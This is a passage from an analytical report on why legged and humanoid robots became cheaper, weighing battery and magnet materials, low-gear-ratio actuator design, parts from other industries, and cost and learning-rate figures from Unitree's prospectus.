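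Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, criticises the solar study for overlooking chance. He argues that solar power would probably still be expensive without a series of lucky interactions between people and events, which he calls the "butterfly effect". His criticism also applies to the battery study. The method divides the savings that occurred among their causes, but it can't be used to work out what would have happened without one of those causes. Without better cathodes, fewer people might have bought lithium-ion batteries, and the savings from larger factories might never have come.

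### What cheaper cells save on a robot

Even if research caused the whole fall in battery costs, the direct saving on a humanoid would be small. Suppose a mid-sized robot carries half a kilowatt-hour of cells. They would come to about 405 dollars at late-1990s costs and about 105 dollars at early-2010s costs. The 300-dollar difference is roughly 3 percent of the nearly 9,000 dollars that Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate for the parts of Unitree's G1.

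Better cells make more difference to the robot's weight. On the study's figures, half a kilowatt-hour would take about 95 of the older cells but only about 46 of the newer ones. At around 45 grams a cell, using the older ones would add some 2 kilograms, plus the weight of a larger case. The robot would then need stronger leg motors, which would draw more power. A designer in 1998 could have built a walking humanoid, but would have struggled to make one as light as the 27-kilogram R1.

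This indirect benefit is probably the better argument for the materials view, though its effect on cost is much harder to estimate. It also barely shows up in comparisons between recent robots, because the cells in the study were already on sale by 2015, eight years before Unitree launched the H1. The cells can help explain why a small humanoid is possible at all, but not why a full-size one cost so much less in 2026 than in 2023.

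### The magnets in the motors

Robot magnets are the strongest case for crediting cheaper robots to a single discovery. In the 1970s the best permanent magnets contained samarium and cobalt, which the European Patent Office's *Masato Sagawa* describes as an expensive combination. Sagawa, a materials scientist at a Japanese electronics company, was trying to make these magnets less brittle in 1975 when he began to wonder about iron (ASM International, 2023). Iron is abundant and strongly magnetic, but magnets based on it lost their magnetism too easily.

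His employer turned down the project, so he wrote to a smaller firm, Sumitomo Special Metals, whose president hired him. Kobe University's *SAGAWA Masato* (2025) dates the finished neodymium magnet to 1982, shortly after the move. John Croat independently discovered the same kind of magnet at General Motors, where his group was assigned to develop strong, cheap magnets for car parts. Kyodo News PR Wire links that work to the 1973 oil embargo, which made lighter cars more attractive.

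Sagawa made the magnets by pressing powdered alloy and heating it until the grains bonded, while Croat cooled the molten alloy very quickly. Sagawa's version reached mass production within three years of his patent application. Engineers later developed Croat's process to make thin ring magnets, which now go into high-end servo motors.

Engineers measure a magnet's strength by its maximum energy product, roughly the magnetic energy it can supply per unit of volume. Sagawa's early neodymium magnets reached 320 kilojoules per cubic metre, compared with 240 for samarium-cobalt at the time, according to a Kyodo News PR Wire account of his research. The Government of Japan describes neodymium magnets as about ten times stronger than ferrite, the cheap ceramic type used in many ordinary products.

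For a motor of fixed size and current, torque, or turning force, rises in proportion to the magnetic field, while the magnet's energy product rises with roughly the square of the field. If "ten times as strong as ferrite" refers to energy product, as such comparisons usually do, the field is about √10, or 3.2, times as strong, and the same motor would give about three times the torque per kilogram rather than ten. The same reasoning gives a gain of only about 15 percent over samarium-cobalt, since √(320/240) is 1.15.

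These are rough upper estimates, because the steel in a motor can carry only a limited magnetic field. But they suggest that neodymium magnets gave designers who had been using ferrite far more torque per kilogram, and gave those already using samarium-cobalt slightly better performance from a cheaper material. The new magnets are mostly iron, and the Government of Japan (2022) attributes their rapid spread to their low cost.

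Adding dysprosium later raised the magnets' heat tolerance to nearly 200°C, which allowed their use in motors, according to Kyodo News PR Wire. *John J. Croat*, a biography on the engineering-history site ETHW, lists high-torque servomotors for robots among the uses that followed.

Torque per kilogram matters especially in a legged robot because the upper joints have to move the motors below them. A heavier knee motor requires a bigger hip motor, and the robot then needs a bigger battery. Ferrite motors might have to be about three times as large to produce the same torque, and a humanoid built with them would probably be too heavy to move well. On this evidence, neodymium magnets seem necessary for a light, affordable humanoid.

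But the magnets can be necessary without explaining the recent fall in prices. Robot makers could buy them in 1990, 2010 and 2023, and humanoids stayed expensive throughout. Something else must account for most of the fall since 2023.

Robots may not need a new materials discovery to get cheaper, even if an old one was important. Aircraft once depended on the discovery of a way to make cheap aluminium, but airlines did not need another new metal each time they wanted cheaper planes. Similarly, robot makers continued to cut prices in 2026 while using a magnet alloy from 1982.

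A defender of the materials view could answer that each discovery keeps costs falling only for a time. Kavlak and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously when they warn that silicon panels might run out of room for improvement and recommend public research on other semiconductors as a safeguard. If robots faced a similar limit, we would expect prices to level off near the cost of motors, magnets and metal, however many robots the factories made. The continuing price cuts show that the industry had not reached such a limit by 2026, but not how far away it is.

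### Materials that might come next

Three groups of materials could plausibly lower the cost of robots in the next few years: solid-state battery cells, magnets that use less rare earth, and lighter plastics and alloys. Most of them look more likely to improve a robot's performance than to make it cheaper.

Solid-state cells use a solid electrolyte instead of a liquid one to carry lithium between the electrodes. Battery makers hope this will reduce the risk of fire and let them store more energy per kilogram. Replacing the liquid saves little money by itself. Ziegler and colleagues' figures imply that the liquid accounted for only about 4 percent of a cell's cost in the early 2010s, compared with 34 percent for the cathode, which a solid-state cell still needs.

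Solid-state cells could still become cheap the way earlier cells did, by holding much more energy in the same volume. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that batteries improved quickly because makers could often put a new electrode material into an existing design without changing the rest of the cell. But a solid electrolyte probably requires new manufacturing equipment, so early solid-state cells are likely to cost more.

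Even very cheap battery cells would have a limited effect on the price of a robot. McKinsey estimates that the battery makes up 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so halving its cost would save 2.5 to 5 percent. A buyer would be more likely to choose solid-state cells to make the robot run longer, which matters for work such as police patrols.

Magnets with less rare earth are closer to use. Manufacturers can reduce the dysprosium in a neodymium magnet by concentrating it at the edges of the alloy's grains, where it does most to keep the magnet from losing strength. Here too the saving per robot is small. Even if a G1-sized robot contained 2 kilograms of magnets at the invented price of 80 dollars per kilogram, they would account for only 160 dollars, or less than 2 percent, of the cost of its parts. Reducing exposure to export controls on rare earths is a stronger reason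 for a robot maker to use these magnets.

Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but their weaker field would force designers to use larger motors. A new rare-earth-free alloy that matched the strength of neodymium magnets would avoid that problem and protect the supply of motors in a shortage. In normal times, though, it could save no more than the cost of the magnets it replaced.

Lighter structural materials have made the most progress in robots on sale, since Noetix already uses composites in the Bumi. It is less certain that they save money. PEEK, a strong plastic, costs five to ten times as much as ordinary plastic, so replacing 100 dollars' worth of ordinary plastic in a robot with the same amount of PEEK would add 400 to 900 dollars. The maker might recover some of that by using smaller motors, but how much depends partly on what the robot carries.

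Holding a 3-kilogram arm out horizontally takes about 9 newton-metres of torque, or turning force, if its weight is centred 30 centimetres from the shoulder. If PEEK made the arm a third lighter, this would fall to about 6. But a 3-kilogram load in the hand, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, would add nearly 18 newton-metres with either arm. The lighter arm would then reduce the total from about 26.5 to 23.5, or 11 percent.

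Suppose, generously, that every actuator became 11 percent cheaper as a result. Actuators make up roughly half the cost of a humanoid's parts, or about 4,500 dollars for the G1, so the maker would save about 500 dollars on them. Overall, it would gain 100 dollars at the lower price for PEEK and lose 400 dollars at the higher price.

Magnesium alloys may be a better way to cut costs. They weigh about a third less than aluminium for the same volume, and manufacturers have long used them in car parts and laptop cases. But they are less stiff, so a designer may have to make the limbs thicker, which adds back some of the weight.

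## The case that design changes and parts from other industries made robots cheap

In 2018 a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a 9-kilogram robot dog that could do a backflip. Katz (2018), in *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots*, reports that all of the dog's hardware cost less than a single actuator in the MIT Cheetah, the larger robot whose design he adapted. Both robots used permanent-magnet electric motors, and his laboratory had made only 26 of the new actuators, so the saving didn't come from new materials or mass production of robots.

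A third view of why robots became cheap is that the largest early savings came from a simpler kind of joint and from parts that other industries were already buying in very large numbers. Katz's robot is the best evidence for this view.

### From hydraulic legs to electric ones

Early Boston Dynamics robots such as BigDog had petrol engines and hydraulic legs, which made them too large, noisy and polluting for practical use, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In a hydraulic leg, a pump pushes oil through valves into pistons that move the joints. Engineers had good reasons to use hydraulics anyway. Katz explains that the oil spreads the shock of a footfall over a large surface instead of a few gear teeth, and that hydraulics can deliver a lot of force at an ankle or wrist without making the limb much heavier. But the moving oil wastes energy, and some of it leaks inside the valves.

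Wang Xingxing, who later founded Unitree, began building quadrupeds as a postgraduate in 2013. In KrASIA's *Unitree Robotics develops personal robot dogs that can jog with you*, he recalls that most agile four-legged robots were then hydraulic and expensive, and that he realised a battery-powered electric motor could make them cheaper. *Review of Quadruped Robots for Dynamic Locomotion* (2020) found that by the end of the decade electric legs were more widely used than hydraulic ones.

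Electric motors alone did not make legs cheap. Many designers paired a small, fast motor with a high-ratio gearbox. A hard landing can break the gears, so they put a spring between the gearbox and the leg. The spring also let them measure force by how far it compressed. But any slack in the gears makes the spring harder to control, so these joints often need precision strain-wave reducers, and many have three position sensors. The MIT Cheetah's designers left out the spring and used a wide, powerful motor with very little gearing.

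### Why a low gear ratio saves money

When a robot's foot hits the ground, the impact pushes the motor backwards through the gearbox. If the gear ratio is N, the rotor, which is the spinning part of the motor, turns N times for each turn of the joint. Accelerating the joint therefore means accelerating the rotor N times as fast, and the gearbox multiplies the rotor's resistance by N again on its way back to the joint. So:

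inertia felt at the joint = N² × inertia of the rotor

The rotor in Katz's actuator has an inertia of 0.000072 kg·m². A 6:1 gearbox multiplies that by 36, so the rotor resists the leg's movement about as much as a 29-gram weight fixed 30 centimetres from the joint. A 100:1 gearbox would multiply it by 10,000, and the same rotor would resist as much as an 8-kilogram weight at that distance.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the low-ratio gearbox, because designers wouldn't fit the same motor to both. Wensing, Wang and colleagues compared the Cheetah, which has a gear ratio of 5.8:1, with a model of HUBO, a humanoid with a ratio of 160:1, in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*. The square of HUBO's ratio is about 760 times the square of the Cheetah's. But the Cheetah's rotor has about 90 times as much inertia as HUBO's, so the inertia felt at HUBO's joint is only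 about 8 times as high.

In an idealised case, doubling a motor's radius without changing its mass doubles its torque, so the gear ratio can be halved. But the rotor's inertia quadruples, which exactly cancels the benefit of the lower ratio. *AthenaZero* (2026), a paper on a two-armed robot, cites the same result and explains that low gearing still helps in practice because real gears add weight, inertia and friction.

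Friction matters most for the cost of a joint. A motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current, which the drive electronics already measure. If the gearbox has little friction, the maker can use the current to estimate how hard the foot is pushing and leave out the force sensor. Katz measured the friction in his gearbox at 0.09 newton-metres plus 4 percent of the torque, so a joint commanded to produce 10 newton-metres delivers about 9.5. *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (2025) describes a robot that detects when its feet touch the ground from motor current, without force sensors in the feet. Its designers cite earlier work in which this method was up to 99.4 percent accurate.

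A low ratio also allows cheaper gears. Katz's gearbox has 0.28 degrees of slack, which would let a foot at the end of a 40-centimetre leg move by about 2 millimetres. He argues that foot placement errors of less than a centimetre are very unlikely to matter, since the robot's estimate of its own position is probably much less accurate.

The main drawbacks are lower accuracy and more heat. When the Cheetah bounded across a force sensor in a test by Wensing and colleagues, the forces it produced differed from the intended ones by an average of 14 to 23 percent vertically and 24 to 34 percent horizontally. The Cheetah still ran well, but errors that large might prevent a robot hand from threading a cable.

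Low gearing makes a motor heat up more when a robot holds a load still. With a tenth of the gear ratio, the same motor needs ten times the current to hold the same load. The heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so it produces a hundred times as much. A larger motor reduces the problem but does not remove it. Katz's actuator can produce 17 newton-metres briefly but only 6.9 continuously without a fan. Wensing and colleagues accept that a slow robot carrying heavy loads might use less energy with a higher gear ratio.

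### Katz's 300-dollar joint

The Cheetah's actuators were expensive because its builders had every component custom-made in small quantities. Katz kept the design and looked for parts he could buy from a catalogue. The parts for each of his actuators cost about 300 dollars in batches of fewer than 50, which he estimates was a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of a Cheetah actuator. At the time, 300 dollars was roughly 2,000 yuan, about Gasgoo's lower price for a single imported strain-wave reducer.

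| Part | What Katz used | What he gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | A motor for large hobby drones, $60 to $90 | Some smoothness, and a little continuous torque |
| Gears | Stock 6:1 gears | Precision |
| Bearings | Ordinary thin bearings at a few dollars each | Strength (one exceeds its rated load by 30 percent in the worst case) |
| Battery | A 24-volt pack for cordless power tools | A shape made to fit the robot |
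| Feet | Squash balls filled with foam | Possibly durability |

The motor made the largest difference. Katz (2016), in *Low cost, high performance actuators for dynamic robots*, noted that the market for drones and model aircraft had produced extremely cheap, powerful motors, which most robot builders had ignored. A better-known drone motor of nearly identical shape and performance cost more than three times as much as the one he chose, so part of his saving came from finding a cheaper seller.

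Much of the rest came from small decisions to leave out what the joint did not need. A single high-grade bearing would have made the output shaft easier to support but raised the cost of the parts by more than half. The first batch of housings came back from the machine shop with misaligned holes, and Katz had to measure the parts and throw out the worst. He then redesigned the housing so a machinist could use one operation to cut most of the holes that had to line up. After that, even very cheap machine shops could make parts that worked.

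The robot has twelve actuators, so their parts came to about 3,600 dollars. A company could not have sold the robot for that, because the figure leaves out the rest of the robot and the work of assembling it. *Stanford Doggo* (2019) describes another university team's quadruped, which uses belts in place of gears and whose materials and machining cost less than 3,000 dollars in total. Neither team had produced robots in any quantity.

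### Did quadruped prices fall before volumes rose?

If design changes caused the early savings, prices should have fallen before companies sold many robots. The launch prices in the table come from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and its senior editor Ackerman; Slashdot's *Chinese Startup Unitree Begins Selling a Headless Robot Dog for $2,700*; VentureBeat; and iFixit's *Unitree Go2*.

| Year | Robot | Starting price | Source |
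|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Unitree Laikago | $20,000 to $30,000 | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2020 | Unitree A1 | under $10,000 | Slashdot |
| 2020 | Boston Dynamics Spot | $74,500 | VentureBeat |
| 2021 | Unitree Go1 | $2,700 | Ackerman |
| 2023 | Unitree Go2 | $1,600 | iFixit |

In China the Go2 started at 9,997 yuan.

Scale can't explain why Unitree's robots were so much cheaper than Spot. Customers were already leasing more than 150 Spots when Boston Dynamics began selling them (Boston Dynamics, 2020), and the company told VentureBeat that it planned to build about 1,000 over the next year. Unitree had priced the Laikago at less than half of Spot's price three years earlier, when it was a start-up launching a new product. Spot is larger and more capable, though, and Boston Dynamics may also have charged a higher margin.

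Unitree's own prices also fell faster than a learning curve would predict. The Go1's price was about 87 percent below the Laikago's lower price. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a drop that large takes nine doublings of cumulative output, roughly a 500-fold increase. If Unitree had sold 50 Laikagos at the original price, it would have needed to build about 25,000 robots by the time the Go1 appeared in 2021. Reliable sales figures for those years are scarce, but this seems far too many for a young company whose first product was a research platform.

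Still, these prices are for different products. The Go1 is a small, 12-kilogram robot, and 2,700 dollars bought only the entry model. The version that researchers could program cost considerably more, so the price drop from the A1 to an equivalent Go1 was much smaller than the one in the table.

Wang mostly credits design. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that he hoped further refinements and higher volume would bring the Laikago's price down. When Ackerman asked him in 2021 how the Go1 could be so cheap, he credited six to seven years of work on successive versions of the hardware and did not mention volume. Wang is an engineer and founded the company, so he might be expected to credit its engineering. SemiAnalysis, which studied the parts in the later Go2, instead credits low-cost, high-volume manufacturing and denies that Unitree sells its quadrupeds at a loss.

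Production scale could explain one part of the fall in price, and design changes and parts from other industries another. Twelve joints at Katz's 300 dollars each would cost more than an entire Go1. Even if Unitree spent half of the Go1's price on joints, each would have cost only about 110 dollars, nearly two-thirds less than Katz's. Larger production runs are a likely reason. But Katz had already cut the cost of a Cheetah actuator by at least nine-tenths without larger runs.

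Unitree did not simply copy MIT. In a speech published by Geopolitechs, Wang claims that XDog, the robot he built as a student, pioneered the low-cost approach worldwide. His claim is hard to verify, and the MIT team was publishing work on the Cheetah's actuators by 2012. Unitree's first product, the Laikago, also had custom motors and force sensors, so it did not yet have all of the savings that Katz describes.

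### What cars, drones and phones supplied

Katz's parts list shows how a robot builder benefits from other industries. His battery pack contained twelve Samsung cells of the same standard size that Ziegler and colleagues studied, and he could buy it ready-made because such packs are made for cordless drills. The main computer used a low-power Intel processor of a kind made for tablets. The actuators communicated over CAN, a wiring standard that Bosch developed for cars. Katz chose it because it tolerates electrical noise well and lets a builder wire several joints in a chain.

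Some of these savings require no effort from the robot builder. Katz notes that Texas Instruments had just released a smaller, cheaper version of the chip that drove his motors. It did the same job, so he expected to use it in the next actuator.

Carmakers' suppliers also bring skills and machinery. Shuanglin Group, which makes motors for adjusting car seats, moved into planetary roller screws for humanoids because both products depend on cutting threads and making gears, its chairman said, according to ECNS. Such moves may eventually ease the shortage of roller-screw capacity that Du and Isayama described, though Shuanglin would still need suitable grinding machines.

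Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may be the most striking example. Early self-driving cars carried lidars that cost tens of thousands of dollars, and by 2023 Unitree could include one in a $1,600 robot. Demand from carmakers probably helped make this possible. But Unitree makes its own lidar, motors and reducers, so it mostly takes smaller parts from other industries, such as lasers, chips, magnets and bearings.

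Phones probably helped in a similar way, by creating a mass market for small cameras and motion sensors. That saving is hard to estimate because few robot makers publish what they pay for such parts. Guo estimates the share of parts that electric-car suppliers can provide, but the saving from those parts is also hard to estimate because he gives no breakdown by cost.

### Control that tolerates cheap hardware

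Software can make up for some kinds of imprecise hardware. To control a motor, the electronics need to know the rotor's angle, which Katz measured with a small magnetic sensor soldered to the circuit board. The sensor could end up a few tenths of a millimetre off centre, and the motor's design magnifies any error in the angle 21 times. Katz wrote a program that turns the motor slowly in both directions, measures the error at each angle and stores a table of corrections, so he didn't have to pay for more precise assembly. To test it, he mounted a sensor 0.75 millimetres off centre. The error was large enough to reverse the direction of the motor's torque, but with the corrections he could not detect any remaining effect on the torque.

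A newer method is to train the robot's controller in simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a huge number of attempts at walking with a simulated robot and gradually adopts whatever earns a higher score. Engineers usually give each simulated robot slightly different friction, weight and motor strength, so the program can't rely on exact values. A real robot whose motors are 10 percent weaker than specified is similar to many it has already controlled.

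Low-ratio joints suit this method because they are easier to simulate. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) explains that slack and friction are hard to model, and that a gearbox with fewer gears has less of both. It also notes that the quadrupeds known for jumping and parkour, including the Go1, all use low-ratio joints.

Training in simulation can't have caused the earliest savings. Katz's robot did its backflip in 2018 with a conventional method, in which a computer calculated the best sequence of joint torques in advance. Simulation may have done more to increase sales later, by making cheap robots useful enough to buy. Training in simulation also can't give a weak motor more torque, so it lowers the cost of a robot only where the maker was paying for more precision than the task required.

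### What scale and materials research contributed

Supporters of the scale view can answer that the borrowed parts were cheap because other industries were making them at scale. Katz agrees, and attributes the low price of drone motors to factories that produce them in huge quantities. Scale therefore deserves part of the credit, but the savings depended on sales of drones, drills and cars, which a buyer of robots can hardly influence.

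If a government ordered 100,000 humanoids, as in the earlier example, and each carried half a kilowatt-hour of battery cells, the order would need 50,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as 800 electric cars. That is far too little to change the price of cells. The same order would require 2.6 million actuators if each robot had 26 joints, like the R1. That would be a very large order for most actuator suppliers, and their prices might well fall.

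High-performance motors already used neodymium magnets when the Cheetah's actuators cost ten to a hundred times as much as Katz's. So although supporters of the materials view can point to the neodymium magnets in drone motors, those magnets can't explain why Katz's actuators were so much cheaper.

Much of the credit for cheaper robots still belongs to research, though not to materials research. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the Cheetah work, which mainly produced a method for designing joints and the measurements to support it. A government that wanted cheaper robots but funded only research on new materials would not have paid for this work.

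Engineers could read about low-ratio joints years before humanoids became cheap, which is a harder problem for the design view. Unitree still charged 650,000 yuan for the H1 in 2023. The later models are cheaper partly because they are smaller. Katz calculates that the torque a joint needs rises with the fourth power of the robot's length, because a robot twice as tall weighs eight times as much and has legs twice as long. By this rule, the 123-centimetre R1 would need about a fifth of the joint torque of the 180-centimetre H1, but the R1 is heavier than a scaled-down H1 would be, so two-fifths is probably more accurate.

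Smaller joints therefore explain a good part of the R1's low price, but not the 72 percent fall in the price of the cheapest full-size humanoid. Larger output and stronger competition are more likely causes of that fall than the invention of the low-ratio joint.

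## What Unitree's accounts show about price and cost

Most robot makers keep their costs secret. Unitree had to publish its own in 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange, because applicants must issue a prospectus telling investors about their finances and risks. Unitree's May draft gives the number of robots it sold each year from 2023 to 2025, the revenue from them and the cost of making them. An earlier draft, from March, also covers 2022.

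The figures deserve more trust than the company's explanations of them. Accountants audited the annual figures, but the company wrote the explanations for potential investors, so it had reason to emphasise its own engineering.

A robot's price is its unit cost plus the gross profit on its sale, so any fall in price equals the fall in unit cost plus the fall in gross profit per robot.

### Four-legged robots

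| Year | Quadrupeds sold | Average price (yuan) | Unit cost (yuan) | Gross profit per robot (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 | 22,300 | 16,400 | 42% |
| 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 | 16,700 | 44% |
| 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,600 | 16,700 | 52% |
| 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 | 17,200 | 57% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the average price of a Unitree quadruped fell by about 8,300 yuan and its unit cost by about 9,200 yuan. The fall in cost was large enough to account for the entire fall in price. Unitree passed on nearly all of its savings to customers, so its gross profit per robot hardly changed. Its gross margin rose mainly because that profit became a larger share of a lower price.

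The result changes slightly if the comparison ends in September 2025, as it did in the March version. By then the price had fallen by 11,400 yuan and the unit cost by 10,200 yuan, so the lower cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall in price.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the last three months of 2025. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year ones gives an average price of about 41,200 yuan and a unit cost of about 16,600 for those months, compared with 27,200 and 12,100 in the first nine. Unit cost rose by more than a third, probably because Unitree sold a larger share of big industrial models, such as the B2, which cost more to make. Manufacturing efficiency is unlikely to have fallen that much in so short a time.

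If the mix of models can move the average unit cost that much within a year, it could also explain a lot of the fall since 2022. Suppose, using invented costs, that a small quadruped always costs 7,000 yuan to make and a large one 60,000. If large robots went from 29 percent of sales to 11.5 percent, the average unit cost would fall from about 22,400 yuan to 13,100, without either model becoming cheaper to build.

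Unitree says that the Go2, its cheap consumer model, made up more of its sales in 2024 and that this lowered the average price. It also says that its main products became cheaper to make. This is plausible, but the published totals combine all of its quadrupeds, so we can't work out how much of the saving came from making the same models more cheaply.

### Humanoids

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Unit cost (yuan) | Gross profit per robot (yuan) | Gross margin |
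|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 520,200 | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 180,400 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 105,100 | 63% |

The average price of a humanoid fell by 427,000 yuan between 2023 and 2025, but the unit cost fell by only about 12,000. Cheaper production therefore accounts for less than 3 percent of the fall in price.

Five robots are too few to support much of a conclusion. Unitree also says that the 2023 figures are not comparable with later ones, because humanoids were scarce and it could charge a high price for them. Comparing 2024 with 2025 is fairer. Between those years, the price fell by 94,000 yuan and the unit cost by about 18,800, so cheaper production accounts for a fifth of the fall in price and lower gross profit per robot accounts for the rest.

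Unitree attributes the lower profit to price cuts it made in 2025 because of competition, and to selling more of the mid-sized G1, which earns a lower margin than the full-size H1. The shift to the G1 could explain the drop by itself. If each H1 earned 520,000 yuan in gross profit, as in 2023, and each G1 earned 60,000 (a guess), a fall in the H1's share of units sold from 26 percent to 10 would lower the average profit per robot from 180,000 yuan to 105,000.

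In 2023, when Unitree had built fewer than ten H1s, the full-size humanoid cost about 73,000 yuan to make and sold for around 600,000. The true cost may have been somewhat higher, since companies can record some of the expense of early machines as research. The average unit cost also rose in 2024, even though the smaller G1 had gone on sale by then. But production cost could explain the H1's price only if the 2023 figure were too low by several hundred thousand yuan.

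Competition is a more likely explanation than scale for much of the 72 percent fall in the price of the cheapest full-size humanoid, from 650,000 yuan for the H1 to 180,000 for EngineAI's robot. A company that could build an H1 for 73,000 yuan could have sold it for 180,000 in 2023 and kept a gross margin of more than half, so the price could have fallen that far without any improvement in manufacturing. EngineAI's own costs may have been different, however.

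Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts for a G1 cost just under $9,000, or about 62,000 yuan at the March 2026 exchange rate. Unitree's average humanoid cost 61,300 yuan to make in 2025, including labour and overhead, and that average includes some of the larger H1s. The estimate for the G1 is therefore probably a little high, unless it describes one of the more expensive versions.

At Unitree's average 2025 price, 100,000 of its humanoids would cost 16.6 billion yuan, of which 10.5 billion would be gross profit. With a margin that large, a government could negotiate a much lower price even if its order did nothing to reduce the cost of production.

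### A learning rate for four-legged robots

Unitree's quadruped figures cover enough robots to estimate a learning rate. The main unknown is how many Unitree had sold before 2022. Each year's unit cost is an average over that year, so it makes sense to match it with the total sold by mid-year.

If Unitree had sold 3,000 quadrupeds before 2022, its total sales would have reached about 4,200 by the middle of 2022 and about 27,200 by the middle of 2025, an increase of 2.7 doublings. Over the same period the unit cost fell to 59 percent of its starting level, so it would have fallen 18 percent with each doubling.

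| Sold before 2022 | Learning rate, using all of 2025 | Learning rate, using January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 18% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 33% |

We can narrow the range by guessing at Unitree's earlier growth. If its sales had doubled every year until 2022, it would have sold about 2,400 quadrupeds before then, and the learning rate would be 17 percent. If sales had grown by 30 percent a year from 2017, as they did between 2022 and 2023, the earlier total would be about 5,900 and the learning rate would be 22 percent. A total of 10,000 seems too high, because Unitree would have had to sell an average of 2,000 a year from 2017 to 2021, nearly as many as it sold in 2022.

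A rate of 17 to 22 percent is close to the 20 percent that Ziegler and Trancik found for battery cells, but this may be a coincidence. Unitree's costs fell unevenly. Assuming 2,400 earlier sales, the rate is 4 percent between 2022 and 2023, 31 percent between 2023 and 2024, and 14 percent between 2024 and 2025. The largest fall came in the year when the Go2's share of sales rose, so a shift towards smaller robots probably explains part of the apparent learning.

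Unit cost also fell by an average of 16 percent a year, and four annual figures are too few to tell whether experience or the passage of time caused the decline.

The rate for humanoids depends mostly on which robots we count. Between 2024 and 2025, their unit cost fell by about 7 percent for each doubling of the number of humanoids sold. But Unitree says that its humanoids share some components with its quadrupeds, so experience with one presumably helps with the other. If we count both kinds of robot, again including 2,400 early quadrupeds, the total grew by a much smaller percentage, so the same fall in cost works out to about 18 percent per doubling.

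Shared parts may also explain why the first H1s were so cheap to build. Unitree sold about 5,500 quadrupeds in 2022 and 2023, which would have required about 66,000 joints at twelve per robot. The H1 was new, but the company already had a lot of practice making motors and gearboxes for legs.

### Parts, labour and overhead

Unitree divides its production cost into direct materials, direct labour and manufacturing overhead, such as factory rent and equipment. This breakdown covers its whole business, including components it sells separately.

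| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct materials | 74% | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| Direct labour | 10% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| Manufacturing overhead | 16% | 13% | 15% | 10% |

"Direct materials" means parts, as in a bill of materials, so the rise to 82 percent does not mean that Unitree began using more advanced substances. The company says the share rose because humanoids, for which materials are a larger share of cost, became a larger part of its business, and because it used labour more efficiently.

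The second explanation fits the figures. Unitree sold 3.7 times as many robots in 2025 as in 2024, but its labour cost rose only 2.6 times and its overhead 2.8 times. Unitree attributes the lower labour and overhead cost per robot to larger scale, more standardised production steps and more skilled workers, so the saving comes from both economies of scale and learning by doing.

Labour and overhead still explain only a minority of the savings on quadrupeds. Quadrupeds accounted for 79 percent of Unitree's production cost in 2022, so the share of their cost that went to parts was probably close to the company average. That implies about 16,500 yuan of parts in each robot. By 2025 each probably contained between 9,600 and 10,700 yuan of parts, depending on whether parts made up 73 or 82 percent of its cost. On this rough estimate, lower spending on parts accounts for 63 to 75 percent of the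 fall in unit cost.

Unitree may have cut its spending on parts by paying less for them, using fewer of them or selling smaller robots. It says in its discussion of margins that higher volume reduced its purchasing costs, but in its discussion of suppliers it says that purchase prices remained broadly stable. If prices were stable, most of the saving on parts must have come from redesign and smaller robots. But the company may have described prices as stable to reassure investors about the risk of rising costs, and it adds that average prices mean little because its parts vary so much.

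There is some evidence for both scale and redesign. Unitree paid its largest supplier 4.6 million yuan in 2023, and paid a different company, its largest supplier in 2025, 43 million. Orders of that size would normally earn better terms. The evidence for redesign is that electronic components fell from 32 percent of purchases in 2023 to 24 percent in 2024. Unitree says this was partly because newer products needed fewer of them, and partly because it had been using up a stockpile from 2022.

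The accounts provide little evidence that Unitree saved money by spreading the cost of a large factory over many robots. At the end of 2025, it owned machinery that had cost only 13 million yuan. Writing all of that off in one year would have come to about 460 yuan per robot sold. Unitree rents its buildings, moves workers between production lines as needed and has no fixed production capacity. This may change, because it plans to spend 624 million yuan on a new manufacturing base, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*.

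Suppliers may have gained more from scale than Unitree did, because they own many of the machines that cut and mould its parts. Suppliers' savings would appear in Unitree's accounts as lower spending on direct materials, mixed with savings from redesign.

Higher volume helped Unitree most clearly by spreading research spending over more robots, which made low prices sustainable even where volume did not make robots much cheaper to build. Unitree spent about 16,000 yuan on research for each robot it sold in 2023, nearly as much as its gross profit on a quadruped. By 2025 research spending had almost tripled, but it came to only about 5,100 yuan per robot because sales had grown ninefold. Excluding one-off items, which in 2025 were mainly the cost of shares for employees, the company went from a loss of 18 million yuan in 2023 to a profit of 591 million in 2025, although its gross profit per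 quadruped rose by only about 3 percent.

Subsidies to Unitree don't explain its low prices. The company recorded 17.7 million yuan in government grants in 2025, about 630 yuan for each robot sold. Purchases by state bodies and state-funded universities may have helped the company more.

### Making joints in-house

Unitree mainly credits its low costs to developing core parts itself, including motors, reducers and complete joints. At an online event for investors in August 2026, its finance chief, Wang Feng, said that better production processes had greatly reduced the cost of making quadrupeds, while higher volume had somewhat reduced purchasing costs (郑, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*).

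His emphasis on production seems to conflict with the estimate that most of the savings came from parts, but that may depend on what he counts as a production saving. If Unitree starts making a gearbox that it used to buy, it pays for metal gears instead of a finished gearbox, and no longer pays the supplier's profit. The change happens in its own factory, but most of the saving appears under direct materials.

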